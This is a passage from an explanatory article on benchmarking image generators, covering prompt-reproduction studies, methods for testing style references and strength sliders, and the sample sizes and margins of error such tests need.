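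All ten models in the main study date from 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI and Google released image generators built around large language models. Nobody appears to have repeated the benchmark on current models. The closest newer test is *AtelierEval* (2026), in which 24 novices and 24 skilled users wrote prompts for several kinds of task. In the imitation tasks, they tried to reproduce a target image with a single prompt, without seeing the result. Each prompt produced four images, and an automated judge picked the best one and checked it against a list of 10 to 20 features of the target.

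The targets were photographs, drawings and generated images that the researchers had edited, so the model under test had not produced them. Two experts first had to reproduce every target with all the listed features, which shows that the goals were achievable, but not necessarily with every model. The table gives the share of listed features that appeared in the resulting images. The last column gives the results when Gemini 3 Pro looked at the target and wrote the prompt with detailed instructions.

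| Image model | Novices | Skilled users | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 38.0% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
| FLUX.1 Pro | 40.9% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 43.8% | 70.4% | 77.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.2% | 73.0% | 81.9% |

Novices gained almost nothing from the better models, apparently because their prompts mentioned only 40.4% of the features, compared with 71.3% for skilled users. With SDXL, the model was the obstacle, since even skilled users' prompts produced only 38.9% of the features. Nano Banana Pro rendered nearly everything skilled users described. If this holds more widely, much of the difficulty with current models has shifted from getting the model to follow a description to writing one.

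The two groups differed in expected time and pay as well as skill. The researchers expected novices to spend 45 to 60 minutes on 30 tasks and paid them $12, while they expected skilled users to spend one and a half to three hours and paid them $50. Some novices might have done much better with more time. Keeping the best of four images probably mattered little, since increasing the number of images from 1 to 16 hardly changed the scores in a check with GPT-Image-1.

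The results for Gemini suggest that a customer who has a picture of the goal should let a language model describe it. A customer with only an idea needs different help, such as a model that asks questions before it writes the prompt. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed some of the details from detailed image descriptions and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description and might lose patience. The reward was the share of the removed details that appeared in the final prompt.

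They then ran 456 sessions with 76 people who were trying to match a reference image. The trained assistant helped them get significantly closer, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that steerability can improve without changing the image model.

Questions only help with things people can put into words. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for designing textures, participants found Nano Banana easy to control when they could describe what they wanted. Some felt that prompts "can only express what is already in my head". A style reference should help most when people can't describe what they want, so it makes sense to test it in the same way.

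### Testing a style reference

The reproduction test works for a style reference if the product also offers style codes. A tester uses one code to generate a picture of a harbour and a target picture of an elephant. The tester then removes the code, uploads the harbour as a style reference, and asks for an elephant. The product has already made an elephant in this style, so if the new one has the wrong look, the reference feature is at fault rather than the model's range. If the reference were a customer's own painting, the model might not be able to produce the style at all, and the test couldn't distinguish that from a failure of the reference feature.

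Most products don't offer codes, and customers mainly want to know how often a reference works. To measure this, a tester could choose 50 prompts in advance and pair each with a different reference that shows an unrelated subject. The tester should run each pair with four seeds, because the same prompt can produce different looks. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) shows four pictograms of New York that Nano Banana Pro made from one prompt, with different backgrounds, lettering and perspective. If a service has no seed setting, the tester can send the same request four times.

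All 200 outputs count, including refusals, which are failures from the customer's point of view. The tester should record the date, the model and style versions, and the style weight. The tester should also switch off any prompt rewriter or save the rewritten prompts.

Raters who don't know how each picture was made then answer three questions:

- Does the picture have the style of the reference?
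- Does it contain objects or layout from the reference that the prompt did not ask for?
- Does it show what the prompt asked for?

A single overall score would hide important differences. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods that use reference images, USO matched the prompts best but scored 0.4395 for style, well below CoTyle's 0.5791. Which is better depends on whether the customer cares more about matching the prompt or the style.

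The same prompts also have to run without the reference, because some plain outputs will happen to have the right look. It is worth adding a third version that describes the style in words. The results might look like this:

| Version | Right style | No leakage | Prompt followed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 97% | 95% | 9% |
| Style described in words | 45% | 97% | 92% | 40% |
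| Style reference | 80% | 85% | 88% | 60% |

In this invented example, the reference raises the share of acceptable pictures by 51 percentage points over a plain prompt, but by only 20 over a good description. It also causes about 12 of the 15 points of apparent leakage. The rest are coincidences, such as a boat the model would have put behind the elephant anyway.

### How many pictures are enough?

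If 60% of 200 independent outputs are acceptable, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about ±7 percentage points. But four pictures made from the same prompt and reference aren't independent. If the style is difficult or the prompt is confusing, all four are likely to fail. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

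Here k is the number of pictures per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the 200 pictures count as about 105 independent ones (200 / 1.9), and the margin grows to about ±9 points. The tester can estimate the real correlation from the results.

More prompts help more than extra seeds do. The margins below assume the same 60% success rate and correlation of 0.3.

| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Pictures | Margin of error |
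|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | ±9.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | ±7.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.8 points |

With 50 prompts, adding seeds would not bring the margin below about ±7.4 points. For a total of 200 pictures, one seed per prompt gives the smallest margin, but the tester can't tell a prompt that always works from one that works half the time. Customers care about that difference, so two to four seeds per prompt are a reasonable compromise.

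Comparing two products requires more data than measuring one. If each score has a margin of ±9.4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about ±13, so scores of 60% and 70% would not show which product is better. Testing both on the same prompts and references and comparing the results pair by pair usually narrows the margin.

### Testing a strength slider

A slider needs to do more than produce the style at one setting. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) distinguish three requirements. Reachability means some input gives the desired result from a particular starting point. Controllability means this is true from all, or nearly all, starting points. Calibration means the result matches the number the user asked for.

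A control can do well on one measure and badly on another. The researchers asked image models for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, a version of FLUX, usually drew more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but it was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Models were worse at putting an object in a requested position, and prompts could not reliably set an image's colour saturation, a basic part of its style.

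The researchers also derive how many samples it takes to find out which results are reachable:

m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

N is the number of levels to distinguish, p is the smallest share of outputs worth detecting, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing a level. Suppose a tester sorts pictures into ten levels of watercolour, from none to very strong, and sets the slider at random each time. The tester needs 104 pictures per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing every level that occurs in at least 5% of outputs. Fifty prompts therefore require 5,200 pictures, which is feasible on a private machine but expensive on some hosted services.

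A smaller test uses five settings, from zero to full strength, with the same 50 prompts and four seeds at each, so that only the strength changes. This takes 1,000 pictures. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) also reuses its prompts across strengths, with 20 for each concept. That may be enough to show a trend, but if each prompt produced one picture, a success rate of 60% would have a margin of about ±21 points. The tester should also follow each seed from one setting to the next, to catch sudden jumps like those KANSteer's developers saw.

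The benchmark needs varied prompts. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL-Turbo. For Simba, the Disney lion, the module worked in the early blocks of the network, but for the pirate Jack Sparrow it worked best in the late ones. A developer who tested only one character would have chosen the wrong blocks for the other. The best setting for Jack Sparrow also lowered the CLIP score for the original prompt from 0.32 to 0.25, so adding the spectacles made the rest of the picture match that prompt less well.

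Some of the benchmark's prompts should already ask for the style. *MidSteer* (2026) tested vectors that turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL. The CASteer method made the change but failed when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, and it also altered pictures of cows and dogs. A watercolour slider could have similar problems if a customer turns it up after writing "watercolour" in the prompt.

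Finally, people can try to match a picture made at a hidden setting. They get the prompt but not the seed, and move the slider until the style looks equally strong. As in Vafa and colleagues' benchmark, the goal is known to be reachable, here because the same slider produced it. If the hidden setting is 0.6 and four people choose 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, their average error is 0.15. An error that large would mean that customers can't make use of steps much finer than 0.15, even if the slider offers them.
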